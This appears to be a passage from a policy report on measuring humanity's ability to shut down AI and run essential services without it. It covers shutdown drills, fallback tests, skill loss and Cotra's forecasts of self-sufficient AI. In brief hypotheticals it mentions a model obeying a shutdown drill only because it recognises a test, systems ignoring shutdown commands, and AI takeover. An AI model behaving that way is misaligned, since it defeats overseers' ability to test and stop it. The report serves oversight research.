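|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Have the national standards institute write standards for controlling AI agents | Introduced on 15 September 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Provide for emergency human control of AI | Senate blocked a fast-track attempt on 16 September; a congressman introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September |
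| California executive order | Ask experts to recommend emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that they work | Creates no shutoff itself |
| NCSC guidance (UK) | Advise organisations to limit agents' access and prepare emergency controls | Published in August 2026 |
| Kill switch (UK) | Create a means of shutting AI down in an emergency | Government rejected it in September 2026 |
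| Reserve Bank of India guidance | Expect firms to be able to override, suspend or deactivate a model, including by a kill switch | Draft, opened for consultation on 24 June 2026 |

Of these, California's order comes closest to producing an indicator, because it asks for independent checks of whether shutoffs work.

### How a passed drill can mislead

A drill announced in advance is a poor test, because staff will be at their desks with the instructions open. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday, whereas AISI's came on a Tuesday morning and the team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Weekend staffing may not explain the difference in response, but a company can't find out if it runs drills only on weekday mornings.

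A short series of shutdown drills can expose a very unreliable procedure but will probably miss rare failures. A system that failed to stop one time in 100 would pass ten drills in a row about 90% of the time, while one that failed one time in four would do so about 6% of the time.

A shutdown test on a single agent leaves out what other agents might do, as well as the tools and services to which an agent in real use would have passed work. A company can easily pass a drill on an idle agent and then fail to shut down the same agent when it is busy.

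Copies elsewhere are the hardest problem, because there may be no full list of them. OpenAI found another version of its model running on its own infrastructure six days after staff had reported that the whole model family was shut down. A developer is much less likely to find copies that customers or thieves run on their own machines. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Her point applies to shutting down all AI. A government trying to stop one dangerous model would have fewer copies to find, though possibly still too many.

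A model might also recognise the drill as a test and obey only for that reason.

### Unannounced and independently recorded drills

An outside inspector could remove several of these weaknesses by running the test at a random time, including nights and weekends, without telling anyone at the company. The inspector would have a harmless agent exceed its limits and start timing then, before anyone ordered it to stop. The measured time would include how long staff took to notice, which accounted for most of the delay in both July incidents.

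As with any indicator, the records must not come from the AI itself. The Eurasia Review article recommends taking them from the systems that grant permissions and carry out actions. After the order, the inspector would list any processes still running, queued jobs, valid credentials and files that later agents could use to resume the work. The inspector would check again a week later for copies the company had missed.

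Regulators could compare the results over time. If the slowest response grew from one hour to three, or the number of leftovers rose with each new model, they would have a warning while the shutdown still worked. They would also have to track how much time was available. If agents came to do twice as much in an hour, a company that still took an hour to respond would have weaker control despite unchanged drill results. The Eurasia Review article recommends reassessing after every new model, added tool or wider permission.

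Steps 4 to 6 of the ladder need a different kind of drill, because no regulator will cut the power to a data centre as a test. An inspector could phone the data centre's operator at three in the morning and time how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to shut it down. Government lawyers could prepare a mock application and ask a retired judge to rule on it. These exercises are cheap, and they would show how many hours or days these steps take, which is currently uncertain.

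Companies have reasonable objections to surprise shutdown drills. Shutting down a live service without warning can hurt its customers, so inspectors might have to use a separate copy or a quiet period, which would make the drill less realistic. An inspector with deep access to a company's systems is also a security risk. A company could still game the drills by keeping a special team on duty at night, though this would at least improve its response to a real emergency.

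Inspectors would need legal authority to run shutdown drills, and the AI Kill Switch Act in its current form would not clearly provide it. Large buyers can act without a new law. A defence ministry or an electricity company could write unannounced drills into its contracts and deny access to its systems to any supplier whose agents could not be stopped in time.

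## Tests of whether essential services can run without AI

A hospital might be able to shut down its AI within a minute but be unable to treat patients an hour later. It can check for this in advance with a fallback test, in which it withdraws the AI for a time and records what happens to the service.

### Loss of service and recovery time

A fallback test gives two main readings. One is the share of the service lost at a given time after the operator withdraws the AI. If S(t) is the level of service after t hours and S₀ is the normal level, then

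loss(t) = 1 − S(t) / S₀

The other measure is recovery time, or how long the service takes to return to a minimum acceptable level and stay there. Companies already set a target like this for computer failures, called the recovery time objective, according to ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*. Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told ITPro that companies should also identify the "minimum viable company", meaning the assets and services that must be restored before operations can continue.

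Suppose two hospitals use AI to read scans, assign beds and schedule operations, and each sets its minimum at 70% of its normal number of patients. Both lose their AI at eight in the morning. The table shows how many patients each hospital treats, as a share of its normal number.

| Time after withdrawal | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40% | 80% |
| 6 hours | 70% | 75% |
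| 1 day | 75% | 60% |
| 3 days | 85% | 45% |
| 20 days | 90% | 70% |

The first hospital's performance drops steeply and then recovers. Staff lose an hour finding paper forms and calling in radiologists, but soon settle into a procedure they have rehearsed. The second hospital's performance barely dips at first, because the AI finished the day's bed plan and most of the scan reports overnight. When that work runs out, unread scans pile up, and few of the remaining doctors can read them. Performance falls for days and recovers only when the hospital hires outside radiologists.

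The first hospital has a recovery time of six hours and the second of 20 days, but the second would have scored higher at every reading in a six-hour drill. A drill therefore has to continue after staff run out of work the AI had already finished. It also has to count mistakes, because a hospital could see its usual number of patients but miss more tumours.

### Exercises on the grid, in the air and in hospitals

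The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the continent's power grid, has held an exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011. Utilities and government agencies respond to scripted cyberattacks and physical attacks. The organisers learn whether the right people talk to one another and how quickly they make decisions, but they can't measure how much electricity customers would lose, because the real grid runs as usual throughout.

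In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours. They could do this because the distributors still had the crews and the equipment still had manual controls.

Airlines practise more often. The US Federal Aviation Administration has advised them to have pilots fly by hand in quiet phases of flight, though this is not a rule. Pilots must pass regular checks in simulators, where an instructor can simulate the loss of an engine or an instrument without endangering passengers. Electricity companies also have simulators for control-room staff, so they could withdraw a simulated AI in the same way.

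Cyberattacks have put hospitals through longer and harsher tests. In May 2021, Ireland's public health service shut down all its computer systems after a ransomware attack. Hospitals went back to paper records and cancelled many appointments, and the service took about four months to restore nearly all its systems. Paper could replace the records because doctors and nurses still made the decisions. A hospital that relied on AI to read scans would also need enough people who could read them if it lost that system.

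No published exercise appears to have deliberately removed AI from a hospital, utility or airline and reported both the loss of service and the recovery time. ITPro advises companies to design fallbacks in advance and test them like any other continuity measure. A fallback might be a second AI model, a reduced service or a manual process. Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC told ITPro that companies deeply reliant on AI have few options today and should prepare several models to switch between.

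### The September 2026 outages

Accidents and government actions have cut off access to AI outside planned tests. On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all failed. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once.

Even the length of the outages is uncertain. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* says the companies resolved them within two to three hours, the last at 10.05 a.m. Pacific time, but IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* cites a tracker that put full restoration at 12.38 p.m. The 340,000 figure comes from Downdetector, a site where users report faults. It shows that many people noticed, but not how much work stopped, how many firms had a fallback or whether the fallbacks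 worked. Nobody appears to have published figures on these.

The outages revealed a weakness in one popular fallback, switching to another company's model. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several suppliers, had problems because Grok and Claude were both failing. Some of the failures may have been linked. SpaceX blamed Grok's outage on its data centre in Memphis and apologised to other companies that rent computing capacity there, and Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX. OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's outage on a routing error, but some users suspected that people who had lost Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. If so, the fallback itself spread the failure. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that the companies had identified no common cause, so the overlap could have been a coincidence or the result of an unidentified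 shared dependency.

Such interruptions are becoming more frequent. The network-testing company Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of fault reports. Across four major AI apps, the count rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. User growth probably explains part of the increase, because an app that gains users during the period will exceed its median more easily.

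An AI outage of two or three hours is a poor test of whether people can do the work themselves, because most will postpone it until the AI is back.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A longer withdrawal began on 12 June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order and the company's objections. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

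The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 was a weak test of whether services can run without AI. The model had been public for only three days, so few customers could have rebuilt their work around it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. New sessions moved to the user's default model or to the slightly older Opus 4.8, while sessions already using Fable 5 ended with an error, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Customers had to switch to a less capable model, which is much easier than replacing AI with people.

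Anthropic has published no measure of lost work. It could have compared customers who had switched to Fable 5 with similar customers who had not, and measured how long each group took to return to its usual output. A few organisations used Mythos 5 to find software weaknesses before attackers did. Their experience would have been more informative because they had the model for its unusual abilities.

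The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the suspension had affected customers in the United Kingdom and raised the question of technological sovereignty. A country whose services rely on foreign models could lose access to those models because of a decision it had no part in, so its fallback tests should include that case.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The oldest and best-measured withdrawal of an AI service took place in Italy in the spring of 2023, when the data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks. Researchers could compare Italians with people elsewhere who still had access.

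*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that the ban had no systematic effect on the output of experienced software developers, while less experienced ones produced more during its first two business days. *Beyond Code* (2025), an analysis of 88,022 users of the code-hosting site GitHub, used the same ban and found that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%. Both results suggest reliance at most, since a developer who loses about 6% of their output can keep working.

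Financial analysts had more trouble. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts who followed the same companies. During the ban, the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts, and those whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing cut back more. Forecasts became less accurate, and the gap between the buying and selling prices of shares widened, a sign of a less efficient market.

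In the study of ChatGPT outages that the Financial Stability Board cited, stock trading volume was roughly 10% below average during the outages, according to Singapore Management University. The university compares this with a fall of 3 to 7% on the first full day of a power cut affecting 0.5% of US electricity customers. The comparison overstates ChatGPT's importance relative to electricity, because the outages hit ChatGPT's users everywhere, whereas the power cuts left 99.5% of customers connected. A fall in trading is also not necessarily a loss of service, because the stock exchanges kept working and some investors may have waited to trade.

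The Italian ban covered only ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, remained available, as did the chatbots Claude and Bard, and developers could get round the block. ChatGPT was only four months old, so its users had recently done the same work without it. A similar ban now would probably cause more disruption, and comparing affected people with unaffected people doing the same job would still be a good way to measure it.

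### Skill loss as the slow part of the fallback

A hospital can print forms in a day and sign a contract with a second supplier in a few months, but training a radiologist takes years. Whether a fallback will work therefore depends heavily on how quickly staff lose skills they no longer use.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Four centres in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a relative fall of 21%.

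The Polish centres in effect ran a fallback test on one skill, and they could repeat it every quarter. But the study was observational, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) groups it with evidence that is largely correlational. The patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in total after the AI arrived, so fatigue or haste could explain part of the fall. Three months of data can't show whether the decline would have continued, or how quickly the doctors would have recovered if they had stopped using AI.

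Liu and colleagues ran randomised experiments to establish cause, giving 1,222 people recruited online either fraction problems or reading-comprehension questions. In each experiment, half or slightly more of the participants had an AI assistant that would supply the answer on request. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three further questions to answer alone. Participants could skip any question, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

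| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment shows the largest gap but is the least reliable. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but those with AI could pass that filter by copying answers, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. The second experiment instead used a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap in correct answers shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

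Lack of practice and lower willingness to persist are more likely explanations for the AI group's worse results than lost skill, since people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. The people without AI had just practised on a dozen similar problems, while those with AI had got used to quick answers. Even without losing skills, staff may perform worse than their training would suggest in the first hours after AI is withdrawn. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who never had AI. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not have caused the difference.

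Liu and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasted for hours or days, or whether it would build up over months of use. Their participants had little to lose by skipping a question, unlike a nurse treating a patient. The experiments show that suddenly withdrawing AI can reduce performance after very brief use, and the Polish study suggests that experienced professionals may lose some skill over months. Forecasting how well a profession could work without AI would require following it for years, which nobody has yet done.

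### The enrichment paradox model

Park, Kim and Han, engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, tried to make such a forecast with the mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox*. It has two main quantities. H is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full skill. D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Skill changes over time according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

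The first term is learning, which is faster when people do more of the work themselves (1 − D), have more room to improve (1 − H), and have more skill to build on (H + ε). The constant ε, set at 0.01, stands for what a society with no skill left could relearn from schools and books. The second term is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants α and β set how fast people learn and forget.

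Delegation has its own equation:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

K is the AI's capability, where 1 matches a human expert. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K − H) and when others around them delegate (the second term). The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two motives. The equations create a feedback loop because delegation erodes skill, and people with less skill have more reason to delegate.

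Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation, at different levels of AI capability.

| AI capability K | Average human skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Skill falls most steeply at about K = 0.85, called the critical threshold. The model is named after a paradox in ecology, in which a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey, much as better AI destabilises human skill in the model.

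Changing the constants moves the threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92. The threshold also depends on random variation. In the equations alone, a society with full skill and no delegation stays that way until K reaches 1. In the simulation, chance pushes some people into delegating before then, and the others follow.

The threshold would be a poor warning sign even if the model were right. Park and colleagues estimate K for real systems by dividing each system's scores on four professional and academic tests by expert human scores. Their estimates are 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 two years later, so by their measure AI crossed the threshold more than three years ago. They caution that test scores may overstate what AI can do at work. Organisations that want a warning would do better to measure H directly, as the Polish centres did.

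### Why relearning slows near zero

If the AI disappears, D = 0 and everybody practises again, so skill grows at a rate of α(H + ε)(1 − H). This rate is about 0.26α at half of full skill, 0.10α at a tenth, and only 0.01α at zero. Growth from zero is about 25 times slower than at half because people have almost nothing to build on and nobody to teach them.

Park and colleagues conclude that a society which delegated a skill for a decade might need centuries to recover it. Their figures don't agree on this. In one place they give about 2,000 time units for skill to climb from zero to half its full level, using a learning rate of α = 0.05. But solving their equation exactly gives

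time = ln(0.51 / 0.005) / (0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92

The figure of 2,000 seems to come from assuming that learning stays as slow as it is at the start, but in the model it speeds up as skill returns. The paper also gives a figure of 77.8 units, which is close to what the equation predicts for a society starting from 1% of full skill. Using the learning rate the paper estimates from national school test scores, α = 0.013, would increase the 92 units to about 350.

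Nobody can convert these numbers into a forecast without knowing how long a time unit is, which the simulations don't specify. Recovery time also depends heavily on ε. If people retain a quarter of the capacity to relearn, recovery takes 28 units instead of 77.8, so manuals, training schools and a few practising experts may matter a great deal.

### What the model assumes and what it shows

The slow recovery follows from the assumption that learning depends on existing skill. This is reasonable for an isolated society, but a hospital that has lost its radiologists can usually hire some from elsewhere. The model applies best when everyone delegates the same skill at the same time.

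There is little evidence for the rates of forgetting. Park and colleagues took one figure from each of four fields and set the forgetting rate, β, to match it, so the model was certain to fit. For colonoscopy, the rate is about 2% a week. If that continued for a year without any relearning, unaided detection would fall by nearly two-thirds. The Polish centres could check this prediction. The aviation figure is even weaker, because Park and colleagues treat the 38% of pilots who failed certain tests as a 38% loss of skill among pilots in general.

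Their broadest test uses school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model explains about 95% of the variation in 102 data points using only three adjustable constants. But curriculum changes, the pandemic and many other factors also affected scores, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot show cause. They also say that existing evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold or the irreversibility, which they call a hypothesis until long-term studies test it.

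The model provides clearer support for practice. Park and colleagues simulated, at K = 0.9, a rule that makes people do a fixed share of their work without AI.

| Share of work done without AI | Average human skill |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

The paper highlights that one AI-free day a week preserves 92% more skill than no rule in its simulation, but this still leaves people with less than a third of full skill. Only the 40% rule lifts them above 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience. Frequent AI failures also preserve skill, because they force people to practise. Skill rises from 0.13 with perfectly reliable AI to 0.35 when AI fails a quarter of the time.

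By this reasoning, occasional drills hardly preserve skill. A two-day exercise every two years takes up less than 0.3% of the time, far below the smallest share in the table. Such an exercise can still show how much skill is left, so a service needs occasional realistic drills to measure its fallback, as well as frequent unaided work to maintain it.

### The cost of a realistic drill

The cheapest useful drill is a shadow run, in which a manual crew works from live data on a copy of the system while the AI keeps running the real service. If an electricity company needs ten control-room posts to balance its network by hand, staffing them for 24 hours takes 240 hours of work. At $100 an hour, the drill would cost $24,000, or about $100,000 a year if run every quarter, which is small for a company that supplies a city. But because the crew's mistakes have no consequences, a shadow run can't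 show how people cope under pressure or how customers react.

A live drill is more realistic but can do harm. A hospital could limit the harm by withdrawing the AI from one ward at a time, keeping it on standby and agreeing beforehand on the conditions for switching it back on. If staff had to end the drill after three hours because patients were at risk, that would also count as a test result. If a one-day drill cut capacity by 15% at a hospital that sees 1,000 outpatients a day, the hospital would have to postpone 150 appointments. Four such drills a year would affect about 600 people.

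Regular unaided work reduces output more than an occasional drill does. Park and colleagues estimate that productivity falls by about 20% on AI-free days, so one such day in five would reduce total output by around 4%. That estimate assumes AI helps only moderately. If staff with AI came to produce ten times as much as they could alone, an AI-free day would lose 90% of its output, and one in five would reduce the total by 18%. Companies that depend most on AI would therefore face the strongest pressure to stop practising. If a company refuses to hold a drill because it has become too dangerous, a regulator should treat that as a very bad sign.

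Drills also have to be frequent enough to catch rapid losses of skill. The Polish doctors' unaided detection fell by a fifth within three months, so a yearly test could miss most of a decline like that. Checking small samples of unaided work every quarter would be cheaper than running full drills and could show when a full drill was urgent.

### How an organisation could pass a drill without a fallback

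An organisation that fears a bad result could schedule its test for a quiet day. Suppose a clinic normally treats 100 patients an hour and can treat 60 without AI. On an ordinary day, the test would show that it loses 40% of its service. On a holiday with 55 patients an hour, it could treat everyone and truthfully report full continuity. Inspectors should ask how many patients an hour the clinic can treat without AI, as well as what share of patients it treated during the test.

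A company could also bring back retired experts to help it pass a drill. The result would then depend on people who may be ill, abroad or dead when a real failure happens. A surprise drill would prevent this, because only the staff on the normal rota would be on duty. An emergency plan can legitimately include recalling experts, but then the inspector should phone them unannounced and record how many arrive and how long they take.

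Managers who know the date of a drill can also hide a weakness by having the AI finish a week's schedules beforehand, or clear the backlog so that staff start with an empty queue. This works best when the drill is short. An inspector could require staff to discard plans the AI made in advance and to continue the drill until the service has met the minimum level for a full day.

A hospital could pass a drill for working without AI while still using it. A doctor under pressure may consult a chatbot on her own phone without meaning to cheat, much as Italian developers could get around their country's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. AI may also remain inside software that nobody thinks of as AI. Inspectors can check network traffic for connections to AI services, but this would not detect a model running on a local machine.

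Operators can manipulate the minimum level, as they can any threshold. If a utility lowers it from 70% to 50% after a poor drill, its recovery time will get shorter although nothing else has changed. Publishing the whole curve would prevent this, because readers could apply their own minimum. Operators will object that attackers could use the curve to learn how long a hospital or power station would be helpless. A regulator could keep individual curves confidential and publish only the number of operators whose recovery time had grown since the last drill.

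## How far AI systems still need human labour

Fallback tests show how well people would manage without AI, but people's ability to regain control also depends on how much AI systems still need human labour. The miners, chip workers and repair crews these systems rely on could refuse to work, which gives people leverage even over a system that ignores shutdown commands.

Workers' leverage over AI systems depends partly on how soon a refusal to work would take effect. Without maintenance crews, a data centre might lose power or cooling within days or weeks. Chip workers would have to hold out much longer, because chips already in use keep working. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still be running after six and a half years. Leverage also depends on whether other people or machines could replace the workers, and robots would be the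 most lasting replacement.

### A population that could outlive humanity

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone because she thought the term "artificial general intelligence" had become too vague to forecast. She defined it as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that sustain them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

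In her thought experiment, the AI systems would first have to keep themselves powered by using robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. They could make their first extra copies by rewriting their software to run more efficiently on the same hardware. Once they had exhausted those efficiency gains, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, they would need substitutes for materials that ran out and protection against threats such as geomagnetic storms.

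The definition covers what AI systems actually do as well as what they could do. If AI could run power stations but people still did the repairs by hand, the systems might fail to build enough robots in time after the last human died. Cotra expects the gap between capability and use to be short. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed. If she is wrong, investigators would have years to watch robots take over jobs that AI could already do.

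Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. She also expects a period when AI systems do most of the research, robots are common, and nobody is sure how replaceable the few remaining human workers are.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three stages that any industry could pass through on the way to full automation. She defined each stage by what would happen to output if people or machines vanished.

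h = 1 − (output without people ÷ normal output)

m = 1 − (output without machines ÷ normal output)

Here h is the share of output lost by removing people, and m is the share lost by removing machines. Adequacy begins when h first drops below 100%, so machines can barely keep going alone. Parity begins when m exceeds h. Supremacy begins when h falls below zero, meaning that removing people would increase output. Chess has reached this stage, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong program.

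The two losses can add up to more than 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. In farming, Cotra thinks removing the machines would probably cut yields by well over 90%, and removing the people would cut them by 100%. The same is true of the made-up research company below.

| Stage | Normal output | People alone | AI alone | Loss without people (h) | Loss without AI (m) |
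|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| Adequacy | 150 | 40 | 3 | 98% | 73% |
| Parity | 400 | 40 | 60 | 85% | 90% |
| Nearly full automation | 1,000 | 40 | 800 | 20% | 96% |
| Supremacy | 2,000 | 40 | 2,100 | −5% | 98% |

At parity, AI contributes more than people do, but the company would lose 85% of its output if its staff stopped working. Researchers therefore keep most of their leverage well after AI becomes the larger contributor. They lose it between parity and the fourth row. That row meets Cotra's definition of fully automated AI research, under which the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%.

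Cotra applied the three stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip plants, their machinery and the power supply. She expected research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She thought progress would probably stop within weeks if agents replaced all human researchers at the time she wrote, though she would not have been totally shocked to learn that research had already reached adequacy. She expected production to follow as companies deployed AI more widely and built enough robots for it to operate.

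A self-sufficient AI population would need roughly what Cotra calls production adequacy, kept up indefinitely. She places this well before production supremacy, by which time she thinks AI systems could easily take over and every country would rely on an automated military. It will be hard to notice when AI research reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could barely do it. Someone would have to test for it, for example by excluding people from a small research project for a month and comparing its progress with that of a similar project that kept its staff.

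### Factories, mines and tacit knowledge

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI could do without people. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics and self-driving cars, put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

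Lee is pessimistic because he has watched robots spread slowly. Six years earlier he had reported on Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements, and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repair costs and thin profit margins held them back. Similarly, Waymo's driverless software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it proved very hard to predict how long it would take to solve the rest.

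Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not yet useful mainly because their software isn't good enough. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots much more valuable. Lee thinks their bodies are also a serious problem. Human hands have a huge number of touch sensors and can control force precisely. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

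Production figures partly support both. Cotra said that manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Lee thought a world without human workers would need between 100 million and a billion. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled every year, the total would reach 100 million after about 13 years and a billion after about 16. That is slightly slower than Cotra's median, and faster doubling would close the gap. If each robot lasted only a week, the number in working order would take about six more years to reach 100 million.

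Lee expects companies to find it cheaper to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. The remaining tasks would be spread around the world. If AI needed a mineral from Chile, somebody would have to be at the mine to do what the machines could not. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked whether anyone would have a reason to automate thousands of obscure components. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots might learn many physical tasks at once, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing around the same time.

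One of Lee's arguments concerns tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people have but have never written down. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. This is because thousands of specialists know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on what these specialists do, and that more intelligent systems might work out the missing knowledge by trial and error.

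If Cotra's first reply is right, chip workers could lose their leverage before any of them lost their jobs. A chip plant that recorded its specialists' work to train an AI would need them less while still employing the same number of people, so the change would not show up in staff numbers.

The table shows what each of them said they would look for in the next two or three years.

| | Would watch | Would change their forecast |
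|---|---|---|
| Cotra | The quality of robotic hands, the number of humanoid robots made, and the share of chip and power production that machines do | Later, if general-purpose robotics stagnated or automation stopped spreading through the production chain |
| Lee | The number, abilities, cost and repairability of humanoid robots | Earlier, if the number of humanoid robots rose quickly, even if they were mediocre |

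If specialised machines improved quickly while humanoid robots stayed rare, Cotra would consider her forecast on track, but Lee would conclude that people were still essential.

None of these measures would detect Cotra's alternative route to self-sufficiency, in which highly intelligent systems direct laboratory work that produces tiny self-replicating machines. This route would need few robots and might give very little warning, though Lee thought it might take decades of research.

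### Readings for a statistician

Cotra wants someone to map the whole AI production chain and find out how many people it needs, then track that number as it shrinks. Her guess is that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions of people, and Lee did not dispute it. Statistical offices could improve on this guess with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. The standard formula for the labour behind a product is

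L = l (I − A)⁻¹ y

where y is a list of the finished goods, such as a year's new data centres, A records what each industry has to buy to make a unit of its own product, l is the hours of work per unit in each industry, and I is the identity matrix. The formula adds the hours in the data centre, the hours in the factories that supplied it, the hours in the mines that supplied the factories, and so on. Suppose every firm in the chain spends 40 cents of each dollar of sales on supplies, and all firms use the same amount of labour per dollar. The total is then 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.67 times the hours worked at the final stage. A survey of data-centre builders alone would miss 40% of the labour.

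Dividing L by the amount of computing power installed gives human hours per unit of new computing power. This ratio can fall without any automation. If better chips let the same 10 million hours of work produce twice as much computing power as the year before, the hours per unit would halve even though the same people had done the same jobs. Total hours should therefore appear beside the ratio. Input-output tables also describe average labour, so they can't identify the few hundred specialists whom nobody could replace.

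A second measure is the number of days a data centre or chip plant can run without anyone intervening. Operators could calculate it from entry records and maintenance logs, and test it by keeping staff off the site until output fell below an agreed level. They would have to exclude remote help, because engineers in another city may be adjusting the machines in a plant with nobody inside. They would also have to record what the site relies on outside, since a data centre that could run alone for 90 days would stop much earlier if its grid needed repair crews every week. Cotra suggested starting more simply, by finding out how physically automated power production and the plants of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC are now.

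Sales figures for robots are easy to find but hard to interpret. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, thinks the current growth in humanoid robots is probably unrepresentative. The numbers are tiny, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work. Even so, Epoch AI notes that production of humanoids is growing faster than production of many other products did at the same stage.

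The work that robots complete without human help would be more informative. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At that rate, a line that handles 1,000 parts an hour would have 40 failures an hour, so someone would have to stay nearby. A repair with 50 steps, each with a 96% success rate, would succeed about 13% of the time. If the rate for each step rose to 99.9%, the repair would succeed about 95% of the time. A regulator could ask manufacturers how many times per thousand operations a person has to step in, including by remote control.

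These physical indicators might change little for years and then change quickly. Cotra told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that she expects AI to outperform the best human experts at any work done on a computer in the early 2030s. Such systems could then use human labour to build robots, and might be able to run the whole process of making more AI within a year or two. If so, the automation of research would give an earlier warning than the number of robots.

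### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

AI systems need two kinds of human labour, research and physical work. There are better figures for research, but AI companies produce nearly all of them. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the one for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who does the work |
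|---|---|
| AL0 | People, with no AI |
| AL1 and AL2 | People, with AI assistance |
| AL3 | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 | AI "leads": it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with no human involvement |

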